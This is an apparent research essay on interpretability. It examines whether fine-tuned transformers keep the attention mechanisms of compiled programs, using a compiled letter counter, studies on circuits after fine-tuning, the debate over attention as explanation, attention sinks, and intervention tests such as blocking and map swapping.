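The existing evidence suggests that the models trained on correlated strings still count a's. The model trained at 0.01 read almost no b's and got nearly every answer wrong without the correlation, and deleting one weight restored the old count. These results are hard to explain if the model had stopped counting a's. It is still unclear whether the uncorrelated model trained at 0.001 counts them too.

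### The same parts with different connections

Studies of larger models often examine whether a circuit survives, meaning a small set of components that can do a task without the rest of the model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how a language model tracks objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F, and the model must complete a sentence about what one box contains.

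To find the circuit in the original model, Llama-7B, they replaced signals between pairs of attention heads with signals from an unrelated prompt and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. This led to a circuit of 72 heads. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
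|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, training small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, training the whole model | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads the same size as the original circuit scored about 0%. The original circuit therefore still accounts for most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, though the two arithmetic models need additional heads to reach their full accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the original heads.

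Prakash and colleagues also copied head outputs from the fine-tuned arithmetic models into the original Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Evidently, the original model's later layers could use these outputs, and an attention map can't show whether they can. However, the interventions did not reveal what one of the circuit's four groups of heads does, so the researchers named that group after its attention pattern.

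These results support the idea that fine-tuning preserves old mechanisms, but under easier conditions than the counter's. The counter had to stop giving its old answer, whereas training on arithmetic happened to improve object tracking, so nothing pushed that model to stop using its old method.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that the original models did badly on. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, Pythia-1.4B went from 18.3% accuracy to 79.2% when they trained all its weights. At several points during fine-tuning, they estimated the importance of every connection between components and kept the top 5% as the circuit. The connections in the circuit changed at two to three times the rate of the components, which changed relatively little. This pattern held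 in three models, for both full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small number of parameters.

Part of that difference arises because Wang and colleagues keep a component in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections stays. A head that loses nine of its ten connections and gains nine new ones adds 18 to the count of changed connections and nothing to the count of changed components. A connection near the 5% cut-off can also enter or leave the circuit after a very small change in its estimated importance. The finding that connections change is therefore more secure than the exact ratio.

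Wang and colleagues contrast their result with Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mainly adds components to an existing circuit. But the models had very different abilities before fine-tuning. Llama-7B could already track objects in two thirds of the prompts, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to improve. Pythia-1.4B mostly failed at arithmetic and probably had to build more of its method.

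The two studies also tested different things. Prakash and colleagues defined their circuit as a list of heads at particular positions, and kept every MLP and all the connections among those heads. If fine-tuning had rewired the same 72 heads, the circuit could still have passed their test. Their experiment with copied outputs is better evidence against major rewiring, because it could work only if the original model could still use the fine-tuned heads' outputs.

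A comparison of attention maps could easily miss this kind of rewiring, because a head's map can change only if the new connections feed into its queries or keys.

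## Can a model do the same task with a different map?

Yes, a transformer can count the a's in a string even if its head attends equally to every token. In BOS c a b a d b a, the head gives each of the eight tokens 1/8 of its attention. If the head's values have one slot for BOS and another for the a's, the head outputs 1/8 in the first slot and 3/8 in the second, and a later layer can divide 3/8 by 1/8 to get 3. The compiled counter reaches the same answer by giving 1/4 of its attention to BOS and 1/4 to each a.

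A changed map after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that the model now computes something else. A model can also get every answer right without the map a programmer would expect.

### What ordinary training finds

Weiss and colleagues compared their RASP programs with transformers that had learned the same tasks from examples. For each of eight tasks, they worked out how many layers and heads the program needs and trained four transformers of that size. Each model learned from 50,000 strings of up to 100 tokens, without information about the program's selectors. On seven tasks, the best of the four models scored above 99.5%. On the eighth, which was to list a string's letters from most to least frequent, the best model scored 96.0%.

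The attention maps fully matched the program on only one task, counting how often each letter occurs in a string that starts with BOS. In both the program and the trained model, each letter attends to BOS and to every copy of itself.

For reversing a string, the match was partial, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) also notes. The program's first head attends evenly to the whole string to compute its length, and its second head makes each position attend to its mirror image. The trained model's second map looked just like the program's, but its first head put more weight on the last position. That position could also supply the length, because the last letter of an n-letter string has index n − 1, and the mirror image of position i is (n − 1) − i. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the model probably computed the length in its own way.

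They also trained smaller models, to see whether the tasks really need as many layers as the programs use. The table gives average accuracies:

| Task | Size the program needs | One layer fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 99.9% | 23.1% |
| Counting how many different letters share each letter's frequency | 99.0% | 40.5% |
| Listing letters by frequency | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Checking nested brackets of one type | 99.3% | 96.9% |
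| Checking nested brackets of two types | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Sorting a string | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Sorting is barely worse with one layer, although the program needs its second layer to move each letter into place. The one-layer models must have sorted in some other way. Their attention was fairly even across the string, and Weiss and colleagues infer that the models counted each letter. For BOS b a c a, even attention gives 1/5 to BOS, 2/5 to the a's, and 1/5 each to b and c. Dividing by the weight on BOS gives two a's, one b and one c. Each position can then work out its own output from these counts without reading from any other position. The first two positions output a, the third b and the fourth c.

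This shortcut works because the alphabet has only 100 letters, so the model can keep a count for each. The program instead compares letters in pairs, which works for an alphabet of any size. The two methods give the same answers on the test strings, but their attention maps are very different.

Reversal shows how much such results depend on the set-up. Zavoral and colleagues' one-layer models reversed strings perfectly or almost perfectly, but Weiss and colleagues' averaged 23.1% accuracy. Zavoral and colleagues used strings of only two letters, trained on a narrow range of lengths, and had the model write its answer one letter at a time. Their models had not learned the program's general method, since they failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training.

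A hand-built solution can also differ from the learned one when both have the same number of layers. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer without a causal mask can invert permutations. Training a model of this kind produced different weights from those in the proof, and both solutions are valid.

### Training towards the programmed map

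Weiss and colleagues also trained models to match the programs' attention as well as their outputs on three tasks: sorting, listing letters by frequency, and counting the letters that share a frequency. They added a penalty for the squared difference between the model's attention weights and the program's, multiplied by 100 because it was otherwise very small. All three models reached 99.0% to 99.9% accuracy, and their maps looked similar to the programmed ones. The models were therefore able to learn the programmed solutions, although ordinary training had produced different ones.

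The evidence is weaker for listing letters by frequency. The program needs only one head in each of the last two layers, but the model had two. The penalty applied to only one, and the published plots show only that one, so the other head may have performed part of the task. Accuracy on this task rose from 96.0% to 99.9%, but this may also be due to longer training, since these models made 250 passes through the data instead of 100.

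Jain and colleagues' compiled counter starts with the programmed map, so it doesn't have to learn it during training. But fine-tuning rewards only correct answers. If another map gives equally good answers, nothing in the training makes the model return to the original.

### The same steps in a different format

A model can also keep the steps of its program but store the intermediate results differently. Lindner and colleagues found an example when they compressed compiled models. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Every layer read and wrote through this matrix. The training gave equal weight to producing the right outputs and to matching each layer's original output.

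A program that computes the fraction of x's so far needed only 6 of its original 14 dimensions. The compression mostly discarded the slots for letters that don't affect the answer. The compressed sorting model mentioned earlier encoded each letter's target position as a single number instead of a category, even though training penalised any mismatch with the original layer outputs.

Lindner and colleagues compared only layer outputs, so their result doesn't show whether the attention maps changed, but there is reason to suspect they did. The second head has to find the letter whose target position equals the attending position's index. With one slot per position, a match scores high and everything else scores low. If the key is a single number t, the score is t times some number set by the query, so the highest score always goes to the largest or smallest t, never to one in the middle. The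 compressed head therefore probably uses other information as well, and its map may be less sharp than the compiled one.

### When different weights give the same output

We can also work out exactly when a row of attention weights can change without affecting the head's output. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, which means nobody could tell from the output which row the head had used.

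Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens whenever the input is long enough. A change to a row has to add up to 0, so that the weights still sum to 1. It also has to leave every entry of the output unchanged. If each value vector has d_v entries, that makes at most d_v + 1 conditions, so with n tokens there are at least

n − d_v − 1

independent ways to change the row. In BERT, where d_v is 64, an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63. The new weights must not be negative either, but a softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, so there is always room for a small change. Brunner and colleagues note an exception for rows that put practically all their weight on one token, which may have no room to change.

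The compiled counter meets the main condition easily. In block 1, only BOS has a nonzero value, so a new row gives the same output if it sums to 1 and keeps the same weight on BOS. With eight tokens, these two constraints leave six independent ways to change the row. In the row with index 1, the 0.75 on the a's could move to the c, the d and the b's, and the model would still output 3. The rows with 1.00 on BOS are examples of the exception, because any change that kept all the weight on BOS would push another token's weight below 0.

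However, Brunner and colleagues consider one input at a time and treat the attention weights as free. A head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and it has to work on every string. Suppose each letter attracts a fixed amount of attention, measured relative to BOS, which attracts 1. The weight on BOS is then 1 / (1 + the letters' total). For the compiled MLP to give the right count, that total must equal the number of a's in every string. Adding an a must therefore raise the total by 1, and adding any other letter must leave it unchanged, so the a's must be the only letters the head attends to. The task therefore does determine the decisive row if the values and the MLP stay as compiled. The even attention in the opening example works only because the values and the later step are different.

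*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the size of the key vectors matters too, because Brunner and colleagues looked only at how a head uses its weights and not at how it computes them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, in a layer whose heads' outputs add up to a single number, heads with different query-key matrices can't reproduce one another's outputs on all inputs, even in combination. The proof assumes inputs that can vary continuously and a layer without MLPs, so it doesn't cover a compiled model, which receives only a fixed set of letters.

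Brunner and colleagues' remedy is "effective attention", which removes the part of each row that has no effect on the output. In BERT, it is the same as ordinary attention for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, and the two differ more as inputs get longer. The peak of attention on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappears in effective attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that the remaining weights may not form a probability distribution, and offers an alternative whose weights do.

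For the counter, effective attention would be misleading. It would keep the 0.25 on BOS and remove the weight on all three a's because their values are 0, even though the a's determine how much weight BOS gets.

When heads share a layer, their attention maps can vary even more without changing the combined output. Suppose one head attends only to the first token and multiplies its value by 10, while another attends only to the second and multiplies its value by 2. The sum of their outputs stays the same if the first head splits its attention 75:25 and multiplies by 14, and the second splits it 25:75 and multiplies by −2. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a synthetic task, where concentrated and spread-out attention can lead to identical predictions. The compiled counter has only one head per layer, so its heads can't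 offset each other this way.

### Matching brackets with almost any map

If training can adjust the values and the MLP as well, the map can vary far more. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. With two types of bracket, [()] is valid and ([)] is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model has to find the last unmatched opening bracket. Programmers usually do this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. In the corresponding map, each position would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

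A transformer can instead let matched brackets cancel out. Suppose the head attends evenly to everything, and each closing bracket has the opposite value to its partner. After ( [ ], the two square brackets cancel and only the round one is left. If an opening bracket gets twice as much attention as its partner, the partner's value has to be twice as large. This works as long as the ratio of attention between the two is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them, which Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. Otherwise, the attention on the opening brackets can follow almost any pattern.

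They prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for perfect prediction at any length, under several assumptions:

- The transformer has two layers, and the first passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth.
- The model rescales the attention output before adding it back to the residual stream. Without this, the signal from the unmatched brackets would fade as the string got longer.
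- For necessity, every token's value must still contribute something after the rescaling.
- For sufficiency, the vectors for different brackets must be linearly independent and the final MLP large enough.

Even attention in both layers meets the balance condition, and models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed this way scored above 99%.

A second theorem shows that in nearly optimal models, matched brackets must come closer to cancelling as the training strings get longer. But "nearly optimal" is very strict here, because the loss must be low enough to guarantee good predictions even on the least likely string. With two types of bracket, a maximum depth of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, the theorem applies to strings of at least 33 brackets. At that length, the limit on the loss already includes a factor of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which puts it far below what real training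 achieves.

The experiments are better evidence about real models. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starting points, and all predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. Most of the models' attention maps did not look like a stack. The researchers measured the difference between two maps by adding up the squared differences between their weights. On one test string, the average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps.

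That random baseline is low because random rows spread their attention widely and so differ little. By contrast, a single pair of rows differs by 2 if each puts all its attention on a different token. In separately trained three-layer models, the third-layer maps differed by about 24 to 26 on average, against a random baseline of 3.33, while the first-layer maps differed by less than 0.25. In the two-layer models, the average difference fell to 0.24 when Wen and colleagues supplied each bracket's type and depth directly instead of using a learned first layer.

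The compiled counter doesn't satisfy the theorems' assumptions, because it has three blocks, no causal mask and no rescaling, and its task is different. Fine-tuning could still compensate for a changed map in the same way, by changing the values. But results from random starting points probably overstate how much the map will vary, because every fine-tuning run starts from nearly the same compiled weights. At low learning rates, the model may never move far enough from those weights to reach a very different solution.

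### Equal accuracy can hide different functions

Wen and colleagues also tested their models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Among models that had seemed equally good, those closer to the balance condition generally did better. A penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy on long strings. In a variant of the task with incomplete strings, balance no longer predicted which models would do well, although the penalty still helped.

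So some of these models with different maps did not compute the same function. Similarly, the letter-ranking model fine-tuned at a rate of 0.1 did well on uncorrelated strings but badly on correlated ones.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used causal interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough to do the task. For transformers that generalised to longer strings than those in training, this often produced a simple, readable program.

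One task can have several simple programs, which is consistent with the variety that Weiss and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found. Counting letters with even attention is also easy to write in RASP. If a fine-tuned model's map no longer matches the original program, it may match another, which is worth looking for before concluding that the model has no clear method.

The search may not have a single answer, though. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation and found that several algorithms could pass the same causal tests. The networks were MLPs computing simple logical functions, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in transformers.

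Among the compiled models, this matters most for the counter that learned to count b's perfectly with a distorted map. Random strings of 45 letters rarely contain more than about a dozen b's, so the model could have learned a method that works only for small counts. Testing it on strings with 30 or 40 b's would help show whether it found another general way to count.

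## When does attention to a token show that the model uses it?

The best evidence that a model uses a token it attends to is that changing the attention changes the answer. A large weight is weaker evidence, because a head can attend heavily to a token that adds almost nothing to its output. But a token that adds nothing to the output can still affect the answer. In the compiled counter, the a's do this by determining the count.

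### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against presenting attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions, as many researchers were doing at the time. (This is Sarthak Jain, not the Samyak Jain who co-led the fine-tuning study.) They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the most attended words should also be important by other measures, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

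They tested mainly LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and keep a running summary, with an attention layer on top. For each input they ranked the words twice, once by attention and once by how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task.

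Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the model fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability for this review by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find a very different set of weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. A few words in the notes probably settle a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

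Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to 0, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model changed the category it gave the text. In their main models, which attend to whole sentences in the last step, removing the most attended sentence usually left the category unchanged, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Removing items in order of a gradient-based score often changed the category sooner than removing them in order of attention. Serrano and Smith still found attention of some use, because when the most attended item mattered less than a random one, the two usually had similar weights.

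Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the shuffled weights don't belong to any working model. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

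For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. But the new weights were less useful in a simpler network that processes each word separately. Trained to classify film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original model had evidently given more weight to informative words. The imitator's weights did as well as the original's on only one of the four datasets.

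The compiled counter shows why the cut link matters. In BOS c a b a d b a, the row with index 1 has four weights of 0.25 and four of 0. If we shuffle them, BOS gets 0.25 half the time, and the model then answers 3 no matter which letters get the other three weights of 0.25. The head computed the 0.25 on BOS from the number of a's, but shuffling bypasses that computation, so someone running this test might wrongly conclude that the a's are unimportant.

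Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether a task needs attention at all. On two news datasets, models with equal weights on every word did almost as well as models with learned weights, so results on those datasets couldn't settle the dispute. The compiled counter does need its attention, because with equal weights BOS would get a weight of 1/8 and the model would answer 7.

Jain and colleagues cite two papers, one by Serrano and Smith and one by Wiegreffe and Pinter, when they introduce attention maps as a method, but neither paper tested transformers. Serrano and Smith note that multi-head attention might behave differently. One of the suspected causes applies to transformers too. An LSTM's vector for a word also contains information about the words around it, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to that word. In Jain and Wallace's simplest models, which don't mix words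 before the attention layer, the average correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Transformers mix words in every layer, so the column labels of a map become less reliable with depth. In the compiled counter, the labels are still accurate in block 1 because block 0's head adds nothing, but fine-tuning could change that.

More recent tests on transformers also give evidence against using raw attention weights to judge which tokens matter. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) ranked tokens by several measures in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to 0 in every layer, then measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention was the poorest guide, and measures that included the value vectors did better.

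### A large weight on a small value

Because a head's output is a weighted sum of the values, a heavily attended token contributes almost nothing if its value is close to 0, as this example with two tokens shows:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 1% |
| second | 0.1 | (0, 9) | (0, 0.9) | 99% |

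On an attention map, the first token would look nine times as important as the second. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the length of weight × value instead, which gives 0.09 for the first token and 0.9 for the second.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, which puts a separator token between passages of text. Many of BERT's heads attend strongly to the separator, but earlier research had found that changing those attention weights hardly affects the model's predictions. They found that the separator's value vectors are short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancel out. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter value vectors, since a word's frequency was strongly related to the length of its vector but not to the attention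 it received.

Length doesn't capture everything, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions also cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weight takes direction into account:

c_j = A_j × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v_j)

Here A_j is the attention weight on token j, v_j is the token's value vector multiplied by the output matrix, and o is the head's total output. The cosine is 1 if v_j points in the same direction as o and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. The contribution weights in a row add up to 1, but individual weights can be negative. The last column of the table above shows the contribution weights for the two tokens.

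For the compiled counter, this measure fails in the same way as effective attention. In the row with index 1, it would give BOS 100% and the a's 0%. Yet a small increase in the score of one a lowers the weight on BOS by 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, per point. A value-weighted map shows which tokens contribute values to a head's output, but not which tokens determine the size of those contributions.

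Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal test has the same limitation. It deletes value vectors, which favors measures that include them, and deleting the a's values in the counter would have no effect because they are already 0. The finding that raw weights are a poor guide probably holds for ordinary language models, where most tokens have substantial values, but it doesn't make value-weighting a safe replacement in a model that counts.

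### Why heads attend to the first token

In language models, the most common case of a large weight on a small value is the attention sink, which is usually the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. In the model with 405 billion parameters, 78% of the heads do.

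A head may attend to a token it barely uses because the softmax forces it to attend to something, even though it often has no useful information to copy. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). Of the tokens they plotted, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore adds very little to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

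Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks force this behaviour. The proof uses a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a marked position and 0 everywhere else. On all but a small fraction of inputs, a one-layer softmax model whose error is close enough to 0 must put almost all its attention on BOS at every unmarked position. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some unmarked position. A model whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the task with no attention on BOS.

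A sink can also turn a head down without switching it off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, a 2026 paper on sink-aware training, works this out for a first token with a value of about 0. The head's output is then

(1 − weight on the first token) × the weighted average of the other tokens' values

If the first token gets 0.9 of the attention, the output is a tenth as large as it would be without the sink.

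Barbero and colleagues think that sinks also limit how much information attention layers mix between positions, because too much mixing would make the positions hard to tell apart. When they replaced one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed BOS. In small models they trained on texts of different lengths, sinks were almost absent with 128-token texts and common with longer ones, as expected if sinks limit mixing.

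The evidence from removing BOS is harder to interpret. In a small model, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. But the model had always seen BOS first in training, so this doesn't show that excessive mixing raised the loss. Models trained without a fixed BOS used whatever token came first as the sink.

The causal mask helps explain why the first position becomes the sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself, so no other token changes its vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the sink to a few early MLPs that give certain tokens extremely large activations. Normalisation then turns these activations into nearly the same vector in every prompt, so later heads can learn to match the resulting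 key regardless of the text.

Attention to a sink can still affect the output, though. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five models, the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others but tended to point slightly against them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that this opposition cancels the small, unwanted contributions of weakly attended tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) redirected attention away from the sinks in two models that process audio and video as well as text, and performance fell.

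In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models that look the same on an attention map. The first has a value close to 0, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. The second has a value of normal size and sends the same information to many positions. Changing the sink's value distinguished the two. For the first kind, setting the value to 0 made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. For the second kind, removing the sink's contribution changed the model's later representations.

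### The BOS token in the compiled counter

In the counter, BOS has a value of 1 in block 1, and the attention weight on it encodes the count. The BOS column still looks like a sink, because six of the eight rows in the example put all their attention on BOS.

The counter's attention to BOS doesn't match either of Fesser and colleagues' two kinds of sink. BOS's value isn't close to 0, so attending to it isn't a way to do nothing. The value also contains no information about the string, because it is the same for every input. All the information is in how much attention BOS receives, whereas in a language model with an empty sink, the weight on the first token scales information from other tokens.

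The reasons for sinks in language models don't explain the counter's design either. The compiled model has three blocks and processes short strings, so there is little risk of excessive mixing. It also has no causal mask, so BOS can attend to the same positions as any other token. Lindner and colleagues require BOS as the fallback for rows that select nothing, which is close to the situation in Ran-Milo's proof.

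Fesser and colleagues' intervention would be a useful test after fine-tuning. If we set the value of BOS in block 1 to 0, the compiled model loses its count completely. If a fine-tuned model still answers correctly after the same change, its count no longer depends on that value, even if the BOS column of its attention map looks the same as before.

### Blocking attention to chosen tokens

We can test whether a head's attention to the a's matters by blocking it and checking whether the answer changes. We set the scores for the a's to minus infinity before the softmax, as in a causal mask, so the remaining tokens share all the attention.

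In the compiled counter's decisive row, blocking one of the three a's raises the weight on BOS from 1/4 to 1/3, and the answer falls from 3 to 2. Blocking all three raises the weight to 1.00, and the answer falls to 0. Blocking the b's changes neither the weight nor the answer.

The test works for the counter only if we rescale the remaining weights after setting the a's weights to 0. If we zero the a's weights after the softmax and leave the others alone, BOS keeps its 0.25 and the model still answers 3, so the a's would seem to have no effect. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for a different reason, to keep the attention output from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training.

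A fine-tuned model that counts the a's and adds 1 should answer 4 on this string. Blocking a single a should lower the answer to 3, and blocking a b should not change it. If blocking the a's has no effect, the attention to them is probably a leftover. Blocking one token at a time is better than blocking all of them at once, because a row with no a's may be unlike anything in the training data. An answer that drops by exactly one for each blocked a is much stronger evidence of counting than an answer that merely changes.

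The test could also help explain how the model that attends to both letters counts b's almost perfectly. Suppose BOS, the three a's and the two b's each get 1/6 of the attention. If the model divides the attention on the b's by the attention on BOS, it gets (2/6) / (1/6) = 2. After we block the a's, BOS and each b get 1/3, so the result is still 2. The model could instead work out the total of five letters and subtract the a's. This would produce the same attention map before the intervention, but blocking the a's in this head should then spoil the answer.

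If blocking attention to a token leaves the answer unchanged, the model may be getting the same information from elsewhere. Serrano and Smith suggest that removing a sentence often had no effect because several sentences pointed to the same topic. Individual a's are not redundant in this way, but another head could still supply their count. Blocking attention to the a's in block 1 alone tests that head. Blocking it in every block tests whether the other positions need to read the a's at all.

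### Swapping maps between the two models

Blocking tests particular tokens, but we can also replace the whole attention map. We run the compiled and the fine-tuned model on the same string, then run one of them again with the other's map in block 1. The model we rerun keeps its own values, MLPs and later blocks. Unlike copying the head's output, swapping the map changes only where the head reads.

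Swapping the counter's attention maps has partial precedents. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave one model's attention weights to another, but they trained the second model to use them, so its success showed only that the weights were informative. Lindner and colleagues propose replacing parts of a trained model with compiled parts to measure how well researchers understand it. Swapping the counter's maps would need no further training, and we can predict the result from the program.

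For BOS c a b a d b a, with its three a's and two b's, the main outcomes would be:

| Map | Model that receives it | Answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| compiled | fine-tuned | 3 | everything after the map still works as compiled |
| compiled | fine-tuned | 2 | the model can count b's without its new map |
| compiled | fine-tuned | 4 | the added 1 comes from outside the map |
| fine-tuned | compiled | 2 | the new map is enough to count b's |
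| fine-tuned | compiled | 3 | the map has not changed in a way that affects the count |
| fine-tuned | compiled | 4 | a small shift in attention adds the 1 |
| fine-tuned | compiled | 5 | the head attends to both letters, and later steps must separate them |

When the compiled model is the recipient, we can predict the answer from the attention map alone, because the answer depends only on the weight on BOS in the decisive row. That weight is worth publishing as a number, since a plot can't show it precisely enough.

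Swapping the attention maps could also locate the wrapper in the two counters where deleting a single weight restored the old count. In the model trained at 0.001, that weight seems to be in the key matrix. If so, the model adds 1 through its attention map, and the compiled model should give the shortcut's answer when it receives that map. In the model trained at 0.01, the weight seems to be in the value matrix. If so, the compiled model should keep its own answer when it receives the fine-tuned map, and the fine-tuned model should still add 1 when it receives the compiled map.

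An answer that fits none of these cases would be less useful, because the fine-tuned values and MLPs may have adapted to the new map and could fail with the old one even if each part still does something sensible. Any single string can also produce the expected number by accident. The swap therefore needs many strings for which the possible answers differ, and a control in which the donor is the same fine-tuned model trained with another seed.

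### A stricter test of a match

Blocking and swapping both test one attention layer. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, applies the same idea to every step of a program. They built it to test interpretability methods on models whose mechanisms are known but whose weights look more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's do.

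The researchers start with a program and decide which part of the transformer should carry out each step. They then train the transformer with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to both the program and the transformer. For example, if they replace the program's count of three a's with a count of five from another string, the program outputs 5. When they make the same replacement in the part of the transformer assigned to the count, the transformer must also output 5. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs.

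This requirement alone would allow the transformer to use other parts as well. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, which makes their method "strict": changing a part that has no role in the program must leave the answer unchanged. Training also still rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. They used the method on programs compiled with Tracr and on a larger circuit that identifies which person in a sentence receives something.

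We would use these interventions to test a fine-tuned counter, not to train it. We could compare the model with three programs: one that counts a's, one that counts b's, and one that counts a's and adds a constant. Each program's score would be the share of string pairs on which the model's answer after an intervention matches the program's.

The strict requirement would let us detect block 0's idle head passing on the fraction of b's, which block 1's map can't show. If we copied that head's output from a string with more b's and the answer rose, we would know that the model was using a route outside the program.

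Interchange interventions check what each part's output does, so a head whose attention map has changed may still pass if it delivers the right intermediate result. A head with the compiled map would fail if later parts no longer used its output. The result also depends on which parts of the model we assign to which steps of the program. If fine-tuning moved the count to a different block, the model could fail the test even though it still ran the same program.

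## What do before-and-after maps show in ordinary language models?

An ordinary language model has no program specifying where each head should attend, so researchers can only compare a head's fine-tuned attention map with its map from before fine-tuning. They therefore need separate evidence about which parts of the model matter for the task.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* compared BERT's attention maps before and after fine-tuning on seven language tasks. The last two layers changed most on six of them. The paper concluded that these layers hold the task-specific features, which assumes that the layers that change most also matter most.

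### Measuring change and importance separately

Li and colleagues tested this assumption in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the models on six datasets, two each for judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They measured the change in attention as the average KL in each layer.

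The average KL per layer was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only about 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. A KL of 7 corresponds to tokens keeping about 1/1,100 of their old weight, though a few extreme rows could also produce that average. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need less change because they already have richer features to reuse. But the two models also belong to different generations, and the smaller one usually made more passes through its training data.

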